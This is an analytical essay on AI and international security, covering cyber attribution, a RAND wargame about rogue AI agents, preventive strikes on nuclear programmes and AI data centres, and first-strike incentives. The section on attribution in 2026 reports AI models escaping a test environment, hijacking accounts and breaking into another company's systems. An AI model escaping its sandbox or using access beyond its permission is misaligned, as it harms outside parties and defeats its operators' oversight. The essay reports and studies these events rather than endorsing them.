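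A threat deters an attack when the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment, exceeds what the attacker would gain. Suppose a small theft is worth 1, the penalty is 5 and the chance of punishment is 10 per cent. The expected penalty is 0.5, so the theft goes ahead. Now suppose a major attack is worth 10, the penalty is 30 and the victim's efforts raise the chance of punishment to 60 per cent. The expected penalty is 18, so the attacker is deterred. These numbers are illustrative, but if Lindsay is right, frequent small cyberattacks are poor evidence about whether threats can deter large ones.

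Baliga and colleagues treat the quality of the evidence as given, whereas Lindsay argues that the victim can improve it when the stakes are high. The two views are compatible, and both have to fit what happened with Stuxnet. It was an ambitious operation against one of Iran's most valuable sites, so Iran had plenty of reason to investigate, but for more than a year it did not know that anyone had attacked. European security researchers found the worm after it had spread to computers around the world, and experts then came to agree on who was probably behind it. Lindsay's argument therefore works best for attacks whose damage is obvious, such as a national blackout, and much less well for sabotage that looks like bad luck.

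### What AI changes

Investigators try to identify attackers by the systems they target, the servers they use, the language and style of their code, and human habits such as working hours. AI agents can work at any hour, and a capable AI can write code in another group's style with comments in another country's language. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, easier imitation leads to more false-flag attacks. AI may also weaken one of Lindsay's reasons for optimism, because if agents do the work of a large team, a major operation no longer needs dozens of people, any of whom might make a mistake or talk.

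AI projects also often fail without sabotage. Suppose one large training run in five fails for ordinary reasons and a rival sabotages one in twenty. When a run fails, the chance that a rival caused it is only about 21 per cent, which is too low for any sensible government to retaliate. If ordinary failures fell to one in a hundred, the chance would rise to about 84 per cent. A laboratory can thus make sabotage easier to recognise by making its own work more reliable, which is the same as reducing false alarms in the model.

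An agent that attacks another country may also have escaped its operator's control. Its government could claim this had happened, and sometimes the claim would be true. Because no threat can deter an accident, the claim would be a useful excuse for a government that had ordered the attack. The more often agents escape, the less an attack by one is evidence that a government ordered it.

AI can also help investigators by searching records of network activity and comparing new code with past attacks far faster than human analysts can. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* says better forensics may strengthen deterrence by punishment, while machine learning may strengthen deterrence by denial. AI agents may also have habits that investigators can recognise. But forensic software that uncovered many more attacks without identifying the attackers could weaken deterrence, as it did in the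 Iranian example. There is too little evidence to tell whether attackers or investigators will gain more from AI. Using AI for defence is the safer choice because it helps regardless of who the attacker is.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Robot Insurgency, one of the scenarios in the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, was about attribution from the start. In it, a cyberattack strikes autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players, acting as the president's senior security advisers, have to recommend a response without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

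RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all, and published the results that October.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In every run the players argued about who was behind the attack, and their advice depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents could spread.

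The players considered these responses incompatible, because a government that mobilised against China in the first week would find it very hard to ask for China's help in the second. They therefore wanted faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks and a back channel to China for dealing with rogue AI. They also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But they were uncomfortable waiting for proof because they feared further attacks, and they said uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive responses.

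The exercise was designed to collect ideas, so it can't show how often a real government would blame the wrong country. RAND also chose a culprit that few governments have had to consider. But experienced officials took part, and they had difficulty because they had to choose between treating China as an enemy and treating it as a partner before they knew who was responsible, not because they were ignorant of AI.

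### How long attribution took in 2026

According to OpenAI's incident report, its models got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the break-in was an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

The intrusion at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct what happened next. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the announcement without realising that the agents were its own. On 19 July OpenAI traced a break-in on its internal systems to its own security tests. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned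 that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then, about a week after the attack, that the break-in on its own systems and the attack on Hugging Face were the same incident.

Earlier activity took much longer to discover. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed that day's events, but other researchers thought the probing went beyond what the company had described. An analyst at the security company SentinelOne said the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". Outsiders took about four months to find the probing, but could quickly recognise the culprit once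 they had a known case to compare it with.

Tracing a state's attack would probably take longer than a week. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, wanted to know the truth and admitted what it found. A government that had ordered an attack would deny it, destroy the records and perhaps plant false ones. However, a state under attack can spy on its suspects, which Hugging Face could not do. These incidents also provide little evidence about deliberate imitation, since nobody tried to make the agents look like someone else's.

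They do show that an operator can be unaware of what its agents have done. If a government in this position denied responsibility, its victim would probably think it was lying. The companies also discovered the link between the two investigations through a routine conversation, which an American and a Chinese laboratory might not have had.

### Covert action or a first strike?

Weak attribution does not help a state that launches a disarming nuclear strike or openly attacks data centres with missiles. Baliga and colleagues quote William Lynn, a US deputy secretary of defence, as saying in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally does not. If a disarming strike succeeded, the victim could not retaliate even if it knew who had attacked, and if it failed, the victim would know whom to hit. A state that wants to coerce its rival also has to say what it wants,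 which gives a strong hint about who it is.

Secret sabotage can be worthwhile even when an open strike is too dangerous. In the earlier model of a declining state, a limited strike was no longer worthwhile once its risk of nuclear war exceeded 12 per cent. Suppose that risk is 30 per cent if the victim identifies the attacker and zero if it doesn't. An open strike is then over the limit, but a covert one with a 30 per cent chance of exposure carries only a 9 per cent risk and is worthwhile. Such sabotage is still a preventive attack, so weak attribution does favour striking first, but mainly in forms short of war.

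But a saboteur who only wants to slow a rival down may have to attack repeatedly. If each attack has a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the victim has a 67 per cent chance of tracing at least one of five, and one may be enough to cast suspicion on the rest. Weak attribution is therefore most useful to a state that will settle for a delay, and less useful to the state with the strongest motive to attack, which expects ruin unless it stops its rival for good.

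Covert action can still lead to open war if the victim blames the wrong country, or identifies the right one but mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack. A third party might even want this, and AI would make it easier to imitate Chinese hackers in an attack on the United States. Better forensics would help, and so would a channel for an accused government to offer evidence of its innocence. Hugging Face and OpenAI solved their case by comparing a list of stolen credentials.

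## Would attacking a rival's AI programme work?

Even a saboteur that escapes blame gains little if its rival is back at work within a month. No government is publicly known to have attacked another country's AI laboratories to slow their work. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which began during the Second World War.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They included the rejected attacks because studying only the attacks that took place would not explain why governments hold back.

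Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical tests suggest that fear of the target matters most. States were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or to consider it, when they had already fought that country, when its government was highly autocratic and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The tests found very little evidence that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking.

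China meets all three conditions from Washington's perspective, since American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. If American officials came to fear Chinese AI as they once feared the Chinese bomb, the historical pattern suggests they would at least discuss an attack. Doreen Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* finds that preventive attacks on nuclear programmes became more common overall between 1942 and 2023, though few governments admit to using force this way.

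### How much time the attacks bought

Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* defines an attack on a nuclear programme as one intended to delay a country's acquisition of the bomb. Delay is hard to measure because it depends on how fast the programme would have moved without the attack.

| Case | Estimated delay | Target's response |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 (considered only) | None | Tested a bomb in October 1964 |
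| Iraq, 1981 | Several years, or none at all | Started a larger, secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | Denied having a reactor and did not retaliate |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Between almost nothing and two years | Replaced the centrifuges and added more |
| Iran, June 2025 | Between a few months and two years | Fired missiles at Israel and a US base, and suspended cooperation with inspectors |
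| Iran, 2026 | Not yet clear | Attacked Gulf states with drones and missiles |

In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join or at least tolerate action against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. A State Department study had argued that an attack would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change much. American analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but debris from China's test showed that it had used enriched uranium. Bombing the plants that worried them most might therefore have missed the one that enriched the uranium.

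In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Israeli leaders believed the raid had put off the danger by years. Dan Reiter and Richard Betts, two political scientists whose work Kreps and Fuhrmann cite, doubt it. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid Saddam Hussein turned to enriching uranium in secret, with a much larger staff. Betts thinks the attack may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991, but had built a large programme that outsiders barely knew about. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

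The raid on Syria is the clearest success. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have started another. Syria depended on a foreign supplier, had little expertise of its own, and was sliding into civil war by 2011. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to pretend that nothing important had happened.

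The Stuxnet worm disabled roughly 1,000 of Iran's 9,000 or so centrifuges. American officials told reporters that it had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Sceptics point out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising while the worm was active, so it may have caused hardly any delay. Iran also built up its own hacking forces, which American officials blamed for attacks on US banks from 2011 onwards.

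Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and estimates of the damage conflict even more openly. President Trump said the bombs had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

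Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Iran might need years to rebuild its big enrichment halls, but before the attack it had made about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for around ten bombs by the inspectors' measure, and a small hidden plant could finish the enrichment. Nobody outside Iran knew how much of it was still usable, and Iran made this harder to find out by suspending cooperation with inspectors.

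The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The attack's effect on the nuclear programme is hard to separate from its effect on the whole government. But the second war began only eight months after the first, so whatever delay the 2025 raids achieved did not make the attackers feel safe. If each attack delays a programme by only two years, the attacker has to keep attacking. If each attack also carried a 5 per cent risk of a major war, five attacks over ten years would carry a total risk of about 23 per cent.

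### What transfers to AI

In these cases, the length of the delay depended on what survived the attack and whether the target could replace the rest by itself. Syria had one reactor and could not replace it. Iran had trained engineers, a domestic supply of centrifuges and a stock of uranium it could move. The American and Chinese AI industries are much more like Iran's programme than Syria's. They have many sites, thousands of experts and large companies that build data centres as a business.

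China shares one weakness with Syria, because it cannot yet make the best AI chips in large numbers and has to get them from abroad. If the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre and also stopped all chip exports to China, it would delay China's AI programme for longer than bombing alone could. American companies buy most of their chips from Taiwan, so China could try to cut off their supply too, though it would have to attack or blockade the island.

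Computing power is an AI programme's scarcest physical input. Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the only constraints on the AI race are financial and physical. An attacker can tighten the physical constraints, and the effect depends on which part of the programme it hits.

| Target | Finding it | Damaging it | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Easy for the largest, which use as much power as a city | Easy with drones or missiles | About two years for a new building, often longer for its power supply |
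| Power supply | Easy, since substations and power lines stand in the open | Easy, but may black out homes and hospitals | Days for a line, years for some large transformers |
| Chip plants | Very easy, since there are few | Easy, because the machines are extremely delicate | Several years |
| Model weights | Hard, since copies can be anywhere | Easy to erase one copy, hard to erase all | Hours, from a surviving copy |
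| Researchers | Fairly easy, since many publish under their own names | Possible only by killing, capturing or intimidating civilians | Years for the best, though colleagues share much of their knowledge |

PitchBook's investor note *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) estimates that the shell of a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, and that the wait for a grid connection is increasingly the bigger obstacle. A company rebuilding on the same site might save time if the grid connection survived. An attacker that wants the longest delay might therefore target the substation instead of the servers, although the victim could bring in generators.

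Chip plants take the longest to replace, but destroying one has little immediate effect because the chips already in data centres keep working. Chip plants are therefore a poor target for a government that fears a breakthrough within months. Some of the most important plants are also in countries that are not involved in the dispute.

According to Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to hold back nine national nuclear programmes. Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in the fifteen years before June 2025, but Iran kept enriching uranium, and Israel killed more than a dozen others that month. AI researchers work for private companies on products that millions of people use, so killing them would be even harder to defend.

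### Copied weights and spare computers

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. To eliminate the model, an attacker has to destroy every copy. If the attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each copy, it would have a 59 per cent chance of destroying all of them if there were five, but only a 12 per cent chance if there were twenty. A country attempting a disarming nuclear strike has the same problem, but an extra missile submarine costs billions of dollars, while an extra copy of a model costs a few hundred.

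Spies may already have stolen copies of a rival's model, and bombing the laboratory that built it would leave those copies intact. Andrew Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission on China that American AI developers are relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and that their business often depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

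Copies also limit the damage when an attack interrupts training, because developers save the partly trained weights at regular intervals. If an attack destroys the data centre on day 60 of a 90-day run, a developer with a one-day-old copy elsewhere loses one day of computation and can finish in 31 days on an equally powerful set of chips. Without the copy, it has to start again.

The developer still needs those chips, and spare capacity can help supply them. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes training clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips and estimates that serving a finished model to users takes about half the power of a training facility. A company that lost its training site could therefore resume training at two sites that had been serving users.

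Suppose a country has ten equal data centres and uses two for its most dangerous project. Destroying those two delays the project only until it can move to two others. To halve the project's computing power, an attacker has to destroy nine of the ten, so a raid on one laboratory would have to become a war against a whole industry. In practice, moving the project would be harder, because training works best on chips that sit close together with very fast connections, and customers would lose services they had paid for. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably accept both problems.

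Spare capacity is less useful once AI systems are doing the research themselves. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run at once depends on its chips, so losing half its chips would slow the work even if all the model weights survived. This is the strongest argument for attacking data centres at that stage. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, research runs ten times faster, so a three-month interruption would deprive the leader of as much progress as 30 months of work at the old pace. But a leader with so much to lose would also have taken over every other data centre it could.

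Secretly corrupting a training run gets around the protection that saved copies provide. If a saboteur corrupts a run on day 10 and the developers notice on day 80, they lose 70 days of work, because every copy saved in between contains the fault. Stuxnet worked similarly, making centrifuges fail while the control room showed normal readings. But the method works only while the developers are unaware of it, and those who frequently test their models would find many faults within days. The saboteur also needs access to the laboratory's systems, which makes this harder than knocking out a power line.

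Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to make all these attacks less rewarding. Keeping copies at distant sites and arranging for companies to share computing power are among the cheapest protections a country could adopt, and neither depends on an adversary's goodwill. Both would also weaken the threats MAIM relies on.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli bombardment began, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), AWS said that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near a third site in Bahrain, damaging it. The strikes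 damaged the buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage.

AWS divides each region into zones, separate groups of data centres meant to back each other up. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline and that core storage, database and computing services failed. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because two zones went down at once.

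Those plans work well against accidents. If each zone had a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three days in a million. An attacker can deliberately make them fail together, so backups have to be outside its reach as well as in a different building. AWS likewise urged its customers to move critical work out of the region, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*.

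The outage affected ordinary customers, though how much is hard to measure. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that it had affected financial institutions (carried by GDN Online as *Amazon cloud units data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*). CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and other platforms were unavailable, though the bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption and did not directly mention AWS.

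When the fire began, AWS expected to need at least a day to restore service. It later warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, and services in the region were still disrupted on 11 March. The drones, which probably cost tens of thousands of dollars each, had disrupted AWS for at least ten days.

The attacks on AWS's Gulf sites show that data centres are easy to damage, as MAIM's supporters claim. They are weaker evidence that such attacks can hold back an AI programme. The sites served banks, shops and government offices, and were not training a leading AI model. Customers with copies in Europe or Asia could carry on from there. A laboratory that lost its main training cluster would have more trouble finding a substitute, but it too would be losing buildings and machines that money can replace.

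Iran said it had chosen the Bahrain site because the US military used it. Under the laws of war, an attacker may target a civilian building only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A cloud data centre may hold a bank's accounts and an army's logistics on neighbouring servers, so a strike on it can have a partly lawful purpose and still do civilians great harm. Other governments can cite Iran's example, whatever lawyers decide about its legality.

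### The CNAS report and the Chinese reaction

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. The lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama White House. He asks how the United States and China would compete if AGI were imminent or already existed, and does not predict whether or when it will arrive.

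In the paper, Stokes examines how far China is pursuing AGI, how the technology could shift power between the two countries, and what choices each government would face. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring either country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, which he thinks might sometimes be impossible. He divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. A preventive attack would make most sense when one country is on the cusp, but Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can see exactly when AGI emerges.

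He recommends that American officials rehearse a scenario in which China is close to AGI, to find out what would make them intervene and how. He also suggests preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, tracking progress more closely, and setting up diplomatic channels with China on AI. He considers whether a country that was behind might turn to sabotage by agents or hackers, or to missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

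Press accounts made this sound more like advice. The TechRadar headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents bombing as Stokes's recommendation, and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, says Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable. Stokes does want officials to take the military option seriously. At an online event on 3 September, he said agencies including the Department of Defense should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. But planning an attack is different from recommending one, and planners often discover why an option would fail.

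Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, responded with an editorial that made no such distinction. It called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and warned that "China will not let this fantasy succeed." It stressed that some of the think tank's founders had gone on to senior government jobs, and suggested that its extreme ideas might enter government too. The editorial argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country could call another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

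The *Global Times* editorial shows how hard it is for a country to prepare for such an attack without provoking its rival, although the newspaper is known for its belligerent tone and its editorials are not statements of Chinese military policy. A Chinese planner who believed that Washington was choosing targets would have good reason to disperse data centres, hide the most important work and prepare to retaliate. The targets that the American exercise was designed around might then move.

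### Attacking a nuclear power

Both countries have reasons to answer a strike with force. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* proposes that the United States treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country itself, and meet the first test of this policy with "decisive force". The policy would leave unclear which companies it covered. If the United States adopted it, China could not be sure that a strike on an empty data centre would stay limited. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, said that an American attack could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers.

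The location of China's national computing hubs adds to the danger. Some are in the north and west, including Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where China has also built fields of missile silos. Chinese officers who saw American bombers or cruise missiles heading for those provinces might not be able to tell whether the targets were computing hubs or silos. The bombers might also have to destroy air defences on the way, which would look like the start of a much larger campaign.

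Even so, a strike on a nuclear power does not always lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones, then agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Both governments could say they had retaliated and stop there. A country that had just lost its best chance of building AGI would find it harder to accept the result, particularly if it believed the attacker was about to take a permanent lead.

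Whether any such risk is worthwhile depends on how much good the delay would do. An attack makes sense only if:

risk of nuclear war < (benefit of the delay − other costs) ÷ loss from nuclear war

Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will use AI to dominate it, and counts domination as a loss of 100. An attack that delays the rival's programme by six months lowers that chance to 27 per cent, which is worth 3. Subtracting 2 for the attack's other harms, such as a conventional war and lost trade, leaves 1. The table uses illustrative numbers to show the highest risk the government should accept for different delays.

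| Effect of the attack | Chance of domination afterwards | Acceptable risk if nuclear war costs 100 | Acceptable risk if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay | 27% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two-year delay | 20% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Permanent end to the programme | 0% | 28% | 2.8% |

These limits hold only if the attack works. If it had an even chance of causing the two-year delay, the acceptable risks in that row would fall to 3 and 0.3 per cent. They would fall further if a failed attack made the rival work harder, as the attack on Osirak may have done.

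How much a delay helps a government depends on what it can do with the time. A six-month delay could let a country that is six months behind catch up, but would leave one that is three years behind still far behind. Two governments close to agreeing on inspections might also benefit from a short pause, though bombing would be a poor way to get one.

Evidence from Iran and the Gulf suggests that a single raid would probably set a large AI industry back by months, unless the attacker also cut off its supply of chips. By the figures above, a delay of that length would justify at most about a one in 100 risk of nuclear war, or one in 1,000 if nuclear war would be ten times as bad as domination. Bombing the Chinese or American mainland seems very unlikely to be that safe. Covert cyber sabotage might be, so it is the more plausible form of attack.

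The record of attacks on nuclear programmes can make a strike on a rival's AI programme look safer than it would be. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the attacks were meant to stop them from getting any. Fuhrmann and Kreps find that fear of retaliation did not deter attackers, but the retaliation in question was nearly always conventional, so we can learn little from their finding about how a government would behave if it might lose its own cities.

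The most relevant case is the Soviet Union's decision not to attack China's nuclear facilities in 1969. After border clashes with China that year, Soviet officials asked foreign diplomats how their governments would react to such a strike. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier and could probably deliver only a few. The Soviet Union chose to negotiate, even though it had an enormous advantage in weapons and strong reasons to fear China's growth.

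## Does AI make a crisis more likely to end in a first strike?

In 1969 Soviet leaders had months to decide whether to attack China's nuclear sites, but leaders in a crisis may have only days or minutes. They worry less about who will be stronger in ten years than about whether their own missiles, radars and communications will still work tomorrow. AI could intensify that worry even if it never gives any state a lasting lead.

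### Why waiting could look more dangerous

In a hypothetical crisis, the United States and China are close to war over Taiwan, and each has 100 mobile missile launchers in the region. AI that finds launchers faster leaves them less time to move before an attack. If an opening salvo could destroy 60 launchers, the side that fired first would have 100 launchers against the other's 40. Both governments can work this out, which feeds the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

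Communications may be an even more tempting target, because an army that loses its satellites and data links may not know where to aim its missiles, even if it still has all of them. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that a network's structure affects how tempting it is to attack. Sending all information through a few central command posts is efficient, but gives an enemy good reason to attack them. If ten bases communicate only through one headquarters, destroying it cuts off all ten, but if each base also has direct links to three others, the enemy has to destroy much more to cut them off.

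Schneider thinks that complicated, overlapping networks create a different danger, unintended escalation. An attacker might disable a satellite to stop conventional missiles, then discover that the satellite also gave warning of nuclear attack. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), she discussed the trade-off between efficiency and resilience and warned that surveillance networks are becoming more entangled with AI.

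Cyberattack also puts the attacker under time pressure. A state that has found a way into a rival's network can't threaten to use it, because the rival would look for the flaw and fix it. A routine software update might fix it anyway. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) cites Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay's argument that this tempts a state to use its access, together with ordinary military force, before the opportunity disappears. If AI finds such flaws faster, states will have more of these opportunities, though defenders using AI will also close them sooner.

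Software might start the fighting. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways existing AI could affect decisions to go to war. It can advise leaders, or it can act by itself in automated self-defence, for example when uncrewed vessels meet at sea or a computer system answers a cyberattack. If such vessels met 1,000 times during a crisis and each meeting had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in gunfire, the chance of at least one exchange of fire would be about 10 per cent. Leaders could still keep the fighting from escalating, but they would first have to work out what had happened and persuade the other side that nobody had ordered it.

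In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Better software might have avoided the mistake, but an officer who trusted the software more might have accepted its warning without question. Erskine and Miller worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces. They think people are especially prone to it when an AI system appears to reason like a person.

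### Better warning and doubtful systems

AI can also make a surprise attack harder. Before a war, a military moves fuel and ammunition, cancels leave and sends ships to sea. Software that compares thousands of satellite images may detect these preparations days earlier than human analysts, which gives the defender time to disperse its forces. In the example above, if early warning cut the number of launchers lost in an opening salvo from 60 to 15, there would be much less reason to fire first.

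Faster analysis can give leaders more time. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and officers need ten to confirm the warning, a president has 15 minutes to decide. If software confirms it in two minutes, the president has 23. Whether this makes the crisis safer depends on how the government uses the extra eight minutes. It could call the other side, or launch its own missiles before the enemy's arrive.

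In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that each side's hackers may already be inside the other's military systems, and neither side can be sure how badly its own systems are compromised. When something fails, a commander can't tell whether the enemy caused it. Fearon thinks that if both sides have this problem to about the same degree, it could be "a mild force for peace", because it makes any complex operation riskier to begin.

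An attack that depends on five systems, each 95 per cent reliable, has a 77 per cent chance of working. If planners also think there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has sabotaged each system, the figure falls to 46 per cent. But the defender's systems may be compromised too, and a government that doubts whether its missiles will fire after an attack has less reason to wait to be attacked. Fearon's argument therefore works best when leaders can put off the decision, and less well when they already believe war is certain.

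A cyberattack on a nuclear command system could create much worse doubts. Lindsay warns in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that it could cause organisational breakdown and confused decisions in a crisis, and lead even rational leaders to miscalculate. An attack meant to prevent a launch might instead leave the rival unable to receive reassurance or order its forces to stand down.

### Attack and defence in conventional war

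Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once more than one state has it. An attacking army usually fires at the defenders to keep them under cover while its troops advance. Fearon asks why better surveillance and targeting would help that covering fire more than they would help the defenders hit the exposed troops.

Drone warfare partly supports him. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, where Armenian forces had few good defences against them. In Ukraine, where both armies use drones heavily, they have helped stall Russian advances. This suggests that a new weapon can favour an attacker with a head start and then favour defenders after it spreads.

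However, the war in Ukraine is better evidence about cheap drones than about AI. Scharre reports in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that, during a visit in 2024, people were piloting most of the drones remotely. These drones were useless without a communications link, which the enemy could jam. AI that lets a drone find its target after losing the link would make jamming less effective. But jamming protects both advancing and defending troops, so it is unclear which side would benefit more.

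Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report written with six colleagues, divides the question into four contests:

1. quantity against quality;
2. hiding against finding;
3. centralised against decentralised command;
4. cyber offence against cyber defence.

In what it calls a preliminary assessment, the report recommends that the American armed forces look for ways to use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which junior commanders know the overall aim and decide how to achieve it. The advice about deception fits with *Hyperwar*, in which Scharre expects AI to make battlefields faster, more lethal and harder to hide on, and camouflage and decoys therefore more valuable.

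The case for more drones over better ones comes from a mathematical model that dates back to the First World War. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes an example from the report in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller force of better ones. In the best-known model of that period, by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, a force's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. A force of 300 drones facing 950 would be outnumbered by just over three to one, so its drones would need to be about ten times as effective to match the larger force.

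Lanchester's model also shows why striking first can matter so much. If two equal forces of 100 weapons fight to the end, they destroy each other. If one side first destroys 30 of the other's weapons by surprise, it wins with about 71 left, because 100² − 70² is 5,100 and the square root of that is about 71. If each side instead has 1,000 cheap weapons, scattered so that a surprise attack still destroys only 30, the attacker wins with about 243 left, or 24 per cent of its force rather than 71 per cent. The model ignores reinforcements, terrain and retreat, but it suggests that surprise is less valuable against large, dispersed forces.

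Mission command and cyber resilience should have a similar effect, because an enemy gains less by destroying a headquarters when units can fight without it. Following RAND's advice might therefore make a crisis more stable. But armed forces would have to follow it before the crisis, and the same cheap drones could also be used for a surprise attack on parked aircraft.

Even when defenders have the advantage on land, whoever fires first can still gain a large advantage. An army that is very hard to drive out of its trenches may depend on a few airfields and ports that missiles could wreck in an hour. This matters especially around Taiwan, where American forces rely on a small number of bases in the western Pacific. AI could make a Chinese landing bloodier and also make a missile attack on those bases more attractive. As a remedy, Fearon and Andrew Lim propose protecting conventional missiles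 the way nuclear powers protect their deterrents, by putting them on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers.

### How rarely states preempt

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argues that states rarely preempt partly because attacking first damages them politically. In October 1973, the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, learned several hours in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. She decided against a preemptive strike, largely because Israel would need American help and looking like the aggressor would put that help at risk.

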